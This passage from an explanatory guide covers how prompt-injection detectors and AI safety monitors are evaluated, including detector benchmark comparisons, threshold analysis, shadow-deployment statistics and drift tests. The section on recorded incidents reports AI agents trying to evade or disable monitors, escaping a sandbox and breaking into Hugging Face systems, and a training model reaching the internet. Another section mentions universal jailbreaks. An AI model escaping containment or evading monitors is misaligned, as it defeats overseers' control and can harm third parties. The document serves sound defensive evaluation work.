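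Rigid plans can also make mistakes harder to correct. After reading the scores of their third test, Pham and Tran found that their registered scoring code kept only the first item of any answer written as a list. This lowered the score of a simple competing method to −70.2, compared with −40.2 when they scored whole answers. The correction reduced their system's lead over that method from about 41 points to 11. They publish both scores and label the corrected one post hoc, meaning that they decided on the correction after seeing the results.

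The company can still correct errors after registering its plan. If it finds one before seeing any results, it can add a dated amendment. If it finds one afterwards, it can report the registered result, the corrected result and the reason for the difference. It can also explore the data in other ways, as long as it labels the findings as exploratory and tests the promising ones on new data.

Some deviations are failures to do something the plan required. Khurdi's record called for a rerun whenever more than 20% of the runs for a pair of model and task ended in errors. Three pairs exceeded that limit, and Khurdi disclosed that none of them were rerun. Leaving out the two pairs to which the rule strictly applied would have raised the miss rate from 0.575 to 0.625, so keeping them weakened the headline result, though it is unknown what a rerun would have found.

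A single final test may be too small, even when the detector is frozen. The company can run the unchanged detector on more fresh sets, provided that it reports all of them. *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (2026), a study of a system that checks a small language model's work before releasing it, did this with 252 new tasks after the main experiment had closed. It reports those results separately and leaves the original verdict unchanged. If the company wants to combine several tests into one estimate, it should register that plan before the first run, because otherwise it could stop adding sets as soon as the combined figure looked good.

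## Test on the inputs the detector will meet

The email company has tested its detector on emails, but the assistant also reads calendar entries and database records. To claim that the detector finds injections in anything the assistant reads, the company needs to run transfer tests, which use kinds of input that were not in the training data.

Transfer tests can refute a general claim about a detector more easily than they can support it. If the detector misses most injections in calendar entries, the claim is false, however well the detector does on emails. If it catches them, the result supports a claim about calendar entries and similar inputs, but the detector could still fail on database records.

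A poor result counts against the detector only if the test is sound. The company should check that the labels are right, that it ran the detector as the documentation prescribes, and that the test had enough cases to rule out bad luck.

### Fifteen detectors on an agent's tool outputs

Liu tested whether scores on a public benchmark predict how well a prompt-injection detector works inside an agent. The study compared fifteen released detectors on three sets of inputs. One is BIPIA, whose injections are in emails, tables and answers to coding questions. The other two, from AgentDojo and τ-bench, contain outputs from an agent's tools, such as transaction lists and booking records. τ-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline.

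AgentDojo includes the correct sequence of tool calls for each of its 97 tasks. Liu ran these calls without a language model or any attack, so all 339 outputs were harmless. Liu then planted attacks wherever AgentDojo allows them, ran the same calls again and compared the outputs. Those that had changed contained an injection, and the rest were harmless.

An earlier attempt to label outputs by searching for the attack text failed because AgentDojo breaks long text into new lines when it formats an output. The search missed every output containing one common attack and labelled them all harmless, so a detector that caught those attacks would have seemed to raise false alarms.

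τ-bench has no attacks of its own. Liu added 62 attacks from another benchmark, InjecAgent, to the names of products, which a seller on a marketplace could write. This gave 584 outputs with injections to compare with 1,533 harmless ones.

The table shows seven of the fifteen detectors. The FPRs are at each detector's default threshold, and the TPRs are at a threshold that flags 1% of the harmless cases in the same test.

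| Detector | FPR, AgentDojo | FPR, τ-bench | TPR, AgentDojo | TPR, τ-bench | TPR, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 4.4% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
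| ProtectAI-v2 | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

A company choosing by BIPIA scores would pick PIGuard, which catches 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA but 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree, by taking the share of pairs of detectors that both put in the same order and subtracting the share they put in opposite orders. Between BIPIA and AgentDojo it is 0.01, so a detector's rank on one is practically useless for predicting its rank on the other. Between AgentDojo and τ-bench it is 0.28, so about 64% of pairs keep their order. With only fifteen detectors, a tau below about 0.4 could easily arise by chance, so we can't tell from this study whether the two agent benchmarks agree slightly or not at all.

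False-alarm results transferred better. The detectors' ranking by FPR was similar on the two agent benchmarks (tau = 0.67), but the rates often changed a great deal. Prismor's rose from 6.5% to 46.2%. An operator could use one agent benchmark to rule out detectors that are likely to raise many false alarms, but not to predict a detector's FPR on the operator's own tools. Results on ordinary text are an even worse guide to that rate. ProtectAI-v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, far below its rates on tool outputs.

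Many of the false alarms were on trivial messages. PIGuard gave the confirmation "Password updated." a score of 1.00. It flagged 29.5% of the harmless AgentDojo outputs, which would have interrupted 59.8% of the tasks.

### How firm the detection rates are

Liu points out that the 1% thresholds favour the detectors, because the study set each threshold on the same harmless cases it used in the test. The AgentDojo thresholds also depend on very few cases. The 585 harmless outputs in the main test are 195 outputs counted once for each of three attack templates, because the attacks did not change them. One output above the threshold gives an FPR of 0.5%, and two give slightly more than 1%, so the two highest-scoring outputs determine the threshold. A prompted Llama model that Liu tested as a judge had a TPR of 55.3%, with a 95% interval from 27% to 75%, because a few harmless outputs had high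 scores.

Those 195 outputs, in which AgentDojo has no place for an attack, are also an easy sample. The other 144 have room for an outsider's text, but this test includes them only with attacks in them. Liu's figures imply that PIGuard, at its default threshold, flags 20% of the 195 but about 42% of the clean versions of the 144. If the test had included those clean versions, the threshold for a 1% FPR might have been higher and PIGuard's TPR even lower. The τ-bench test does include clean versions of the outputs that carry attacks.

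A detector can also catch one kind of attack and miss another in the same documents. Every attack in AgentDojo tries to make the agent do something consequential, such as sending money. BIPIA also has attacks that ask for an unrelated, harmless task. PIGuard caught 93% of these and Prompt Guard 1 caught 39%, but nothing else in the study caught more than 20%. Liu also used a Qwen model as a judge and showed it the user's request. It caught more than half of the attacks on both agent benchmarks, but only 1% of the BIPIA attacks that change how the assistant answers, for example by making it reply in code. Liu's prompt asked the judge about unwanted actions and tasks, so a different question might have produced a better result.

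### What the training data explain

Liu searched the published training data of two detectors for text from the benchmarks. PIGuard's data contain 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, including 31% of the clean emails and 65 of the 75 text attacks in the half of BIPIA meant for training.

The results in the table use only BIPIA's test half, and none of its attacks appear in the training data, so the test was clean by the usual standard. The inputs were still familiar, because the attacks in both halves come from the same generator and sit in the same kinds of document. Including the other half's attacks in the test would have raised PIGuard's TPR only from 95.1% to 97.9%.

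PIGuard's training data also included 53 of the 62 InjecAgent attacks, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. In τ-bench, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing those attacks and 55.8% of the outputs containing the other nine. Training on the wording did not noticeably help when the surrounding text was new, although nine attacks are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

The second search covered five public datasets used to train Horizon-Labs, which contain injections planted in documents and tool outputs. Liu found no attack text from any of the benchmarks in these datasets, yet Horizon-Labs had the highest TPR on both agent benchmarks. Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs whose form resembles their training inputs.

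That explanation fits PIGuard and Horizon-Labs but not every detector in the table. Sheltron was also trained on agent-style inputs, but it caught only 20.1% of the AgentDojo attacks. The model card for Prompt Guard 2 mentions no such training, yet the larger version caught more than half of the attacks on both agent benchmarks. The detectors also differ in size, age and the length of text they can read, so the study cannot isolate the effect of the training inputs. The search could find only exact copies, not paraphrases.

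An audit like this takes little work when the training data are public, and it can show that an impressive transfer result came from a test that didn't measure transfer. When the data are private, an evaluator can ask the developer for an audit or write new test cases.

### Tell a ranking failure from a threshold failure

Suppose the email detector does badly on calendar entries at its registered threshold. The company can find out why by recalibrating the threshold on some of the harmless entries, with the same false-alarm budget, and testing the detector on the remaining data. If performance largely recovers, it was a threshold failure. If the TPR stays low, it was a ranking failure, at least among the high scores that matter for that budget, and the company needs a different detector or more suitable training data.

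Liu's experiments with input format include both cases. Sheltron accepts a tag for the source of a text, and Liu compared the generic tag with the one for tool results. For PIGuard, Liu removed the field names that AgentDojo puts before each value.

| Detector and benchmark | FPR at the default threshold, before and after | TPR at a 1% FPR, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sheltron, τ-bench | 85.6%, 4.4% | 92.3%, 95.2% |
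| Sheltron, AgentDojo | 28.6%, 10.6% | 30.3%, 20.1% |
| PIGuard, AgentDojo | 20.0%, 6.7% | 2.1%, 3.0% |

With the generic tag, Sheltron flagged 85.6% of harmless τ-bench outputs. This was a threshold failure, because a higher threshold would have cut the FPR to 1% and still caught 92.3% of the attacks. The other two rows show ranking failures, because the TPR at a 1% FPR remained low even though the format change removed most of the false alarms.

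PIGuard's AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.83, which gives no hint of a TPR of 2.1% at a 1% FPR.

### A test with thresholds fixed in advance

In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) trained several detectors on 694 prompts from three public collections. They chose each detector's threshold on 149 other prompts from those collections, then applied it unchanged to three tests from other sources. They repeated the process with three random splits of the original data.

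The table gives the average macro-F1 for three of the detectors. Macro-F1 is the mean of the F1 scores for finding dangerous prompts and for finding harmless ones. The simplest detector uses only the frequencies of words and word pairs, while RoBERTa and DeBERTa are small language models trained as classifiers.

| Test data | Word frequencies | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar sources | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
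| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Injections and harmless prompts that resemble them | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| A larger injection benchmark | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

RoBERTa did best of the three detectors on familiar sources, but the word-frequency detector beat it on both injection tests. In the test with harmless lookalikes, all the attacks came from one collection and all the harmless prompts from another, so differences in vocabulary between the collections may have helped the word-frequency detector. Akinrele and Gowda also attribute its lead to regularities in that dataset. A detector could get the same result without using any feature specific to injections, so a pass on one new source is weak evidence for a general claim.

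The results also varied with the training sample, even when the model design and the test stayed the same. On the lookalike test, DeBERTa's TPR at a 5% FPR averaged 60% across three training samples, with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points. One trained version could therefore have passed a transfer test that another failed.

On the larger benchmark, part of RoBERTa's problem was its threshold. It had a higher AUROC than word frequencies (0.84 against 0.74) but a lower macro-F1 at the fixed threshold. Akinrele and Gowda suggest that failures at strict thresholds are largely due to poor calibration, meaning that the scores don't match true probabilities.

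Poor calibration cannot explain the low detection rates reported at fixed false positive rates (FPRs). Those detection rates come from the test's own ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate against the FPR at every threshold. Recalibrating the scores without changing their order would not change the curve. On the larger benchmark, RoBERTa caught only 10% of the attacks at a 1% FPR, so it also failed to rank most attacks above the highest-scoring benign inputs.

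Because the best detector changes from test to test, an evaluator should choose the baseline before seeing the transfer results. Otherwise the company's detector is compared with a baseline that nobody could have known to choose in advance. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) measured this effect for safety routers, which send each request to one of several language models. A single model chosen with the test labels gave harmful answers less often than one chosen on training data. The difference was 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points when the requests were split at random, and 4.5 to 11.3 points when the test used new categories of request. With 44 models to choose from, the router's harm rate was 8.2 points higher than that of the model chosen with the test labels, but 3.1 points lower than that of the model chosen on training data.

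### What live traffic can show about false alarms

Benchmarks only approximate what users send, so developers also run detectors on real traffic. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues report a shadow deployment, in which a classifier scores real requests without acting on them. Their system would have refused 0.05% of queries in production traffic to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026.

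This figure limits the FPR even though nobody labelled the traffic. If f is the share of queries flagged and b is the base rate, then

f = TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b), and therefore FPR ≤ f / (1 − b).

Dangerous queries are rare, so the false-positive rate is at most about 0.05%. This bound comes from real requests by the intended users, and no benchmark could provide it. At thresholds that flagged 0.1% of WildChat prompts, two other systems in the paper flagged 0.073% and 0.038% of production queries, so WildChat's public conversations were only a rough guide to the production rate.

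The bound is an average over all queries, and false alarms probably aren't spread evenly among users. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than a separate classifier did, so a chemist may face a much higher rate than the average user. If false alarms were spread evenly, someone who sends 200 queries a month could have up to a 10% chance of at least one.

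### Missed cases stay unlabelled

The flag rate is little help in estimating the TPR. Suppose a million queries include 100 dangerous ones, and the dashboard shows 500 flags. If the system catches 90 of the dangerous queries, its TPR is 90%, and the other 410 flags are false alarms, an FPR of 0.041%. If it catches none, its TPR is 0%, and all 500 flags are false alarms, an FPR of 0.050%.

Reviewing the 500 flagged queries would show which are false alarms, which gives the precision and a more exact FPR. To learn about misses, reviewers also have to read unflagged queries. If they read a random sample of n and find nothing dangerous, the share of dangerous cases among all unflagged queries is below about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For a sample of 10,000, that limit is 0.03%, or about 300 missed cases per million. A system that had caught 90 dangerous cases could then have a TPR as low as 23%.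 Lowering the limit to 10 missed cases per million would take a sample of about 300,000 with no dangerous queries in it.

Reviewers can learn more from the same effort by sampling some groups more heavily. In the shadow deployment, a probe that uses little compute sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and only those queries could be flagged. Per million queries, the second classifier received but did not flag roughly 54,500, and it never received another 945,000. Suppose reviewers read 5,000 queries from each group and find one dangerous query in the first group and none in the second. They would estimate about 11 misses in the first group, but the second could still contain up to about 570, so even detailed review of the first group cannot replace review of the second.

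A signal that does not depend on the detector can help find those misses. OpenAI had language models search past ChatGPT conversations for ones in which the user's mood worsened, and found that these were roughly twice as likely to contain problems with the model's behaviour. A search like this finds more problems per conversation reviewed, but evaluators still need a sample of the other conversations to estimate how common the problems are.

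Cunningham and colleagues measured missed attacks separately, by paying people to break the system. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, they found one high-risk vulnerability, defined as an attack that drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. The rate was 0.005 high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, compared with 0.009 for an earlier two-stage version and 0.019 for the oldest system tested.

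A rate estimated from a single success is very uncertain. Even if the attempts were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, which includes the rates of both earlier systems. The discovery rate also depends on who is attacking. No participant in the bounty programme found an attack on the two-stage version that answered all eight questions in detail, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks through substantial effort and automated tools. A test with a fixed set of attacks cannot bound a detector's performance against attackers who adapt to it.

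### Recorded and simulated incidents

Serious incidents are too rare for developers to wait for enough new ones to test on, so some replay old ones. Kumari reports that OpenAI described testing its monitors on recorded and simulated incidents in an October 2026 publication. In some of these incidents, AI agents tried to evade or disable the monitors.

OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the recorded activity with its expanded monitoring in place. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. In a live incident in September, a model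 in training reached the internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

The replay uses real behaviour, which a simulation may imitate badly. But OpenAI already knew about the incident when it expanded the monitoring, so the replay is closer to a check that a repair works than to a final test. It also cannot show whether people would have understood the alert and stopped the agents in time. The September case includes a human response to an ongoing incident, but it is one case, and live detections never include incidents the monitors missed. Simulated incidents can supply many labelled cases, including ones that have not happened yet, as long as they resemble what real agents would do. None of these three kinds of evidence gives a false-alarm rate without harmless activity for comparison.

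OpenAI also replayed a small set of internal cases in which a model had taken misaligned actions during long sessions. A new monitoring system caught considerably more of the actions, and OpenAI rated all the ones it missed as low severity. Such ratings are more convincing when reviewers make them before they know which actions the monitor missed. The set contains only cases that someone had already noticed, and these may be easier to detect than cases nobody noticed.

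### Looking for decline without labels

After deployment, the company would like to know whether the detector is getting worse without having to label new emails all the time. Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, propose a statistical test for this. It works in four steps:

1. Take labelled data that played no part in training the classifier, and train a second, simple model to estimate the probability that each of the classifier's answers is correct. Its inputs are features of the classifier's output, such as its confidence.
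2. Average these probabilities over a labelled test set, which gives an estimated accuracy there.
3. Do the same for unlabelled data from the new setting.
4. Test whether the estimated accuracy on the new data is lower by more than a margin m, fixed in advance.

The test assumes that accuracy has fallen too far, and returns "suitable" only if the data give strong evidence against this. Otherwise it returns "inconclusive", which can mean either that the classifier is worse or that the sample was too small.

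On satellite images from different years and regions, the test never returned "suitable" when accuracy had fallen by more than 3 percentage points. This result covers about 8,400 experiments, but they aren't independent because they reuse three trained models and 46 groups of images. The test made some mistakes when accuracy had fallen by less. It was correct in 93% of experiments on classifying toxic comments, the task closest to a safety classifier, but Pouget and colleagues tested that task only on data from the original distribution.

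Several assumptions make the method hard to use for attacks. It covers changes in the inputs as long as the relation between an input and its correct label stays the same, but it does not cover changes in how common each class is, such as a sudden wave of attacks. Users must supply representative data and not manipulate the result. The estimated probabilities must also remain accurate on the new data, and Pouget and colleagues show that the method cannot guarantee its error rate if they don't. The prompt-injection detectors that Biswas tested were highly confident when they missed attacks, so a model that relies on confidence could count those misses as correct answers.

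The method also tracks average accuracy, which barely changes when a detector stops catching rare attacks. If 1 email in 10,000 contains an attack, a fall in the TPR from 90% to zero lowers accuracy by only 0.009 percentage points, so a test with a margin of 1 point would not detect it. The test could still alert the company to a large rise in false alarms, and a change in the scores could prompt someone to label new emails.

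Pouget and colleagues recommend labelling a small sample from the new setting from time to time and using it to correct the margin. If Δ is the estimated accuracy minus the true accuracy, the corrected margin is

m′ = m + Δ(test) − Δ(new).

Suppose the margin, the largest acceptable drop in accuracy from the test set to the new data, is 2 points. If the estimated accuracy is 1 point too high on the test set and 5 points too high on the new data, the corrected margin is 2 + 1 − 5 = −2. The estimate for the new data would therefore have to be at least 2 points higher than the estimate for the test set. This correction is only as reliable as the labelled sample. If 1 email in 10,000 is an attack, a random sample of 300 has about a 3% chance of containing an attack.
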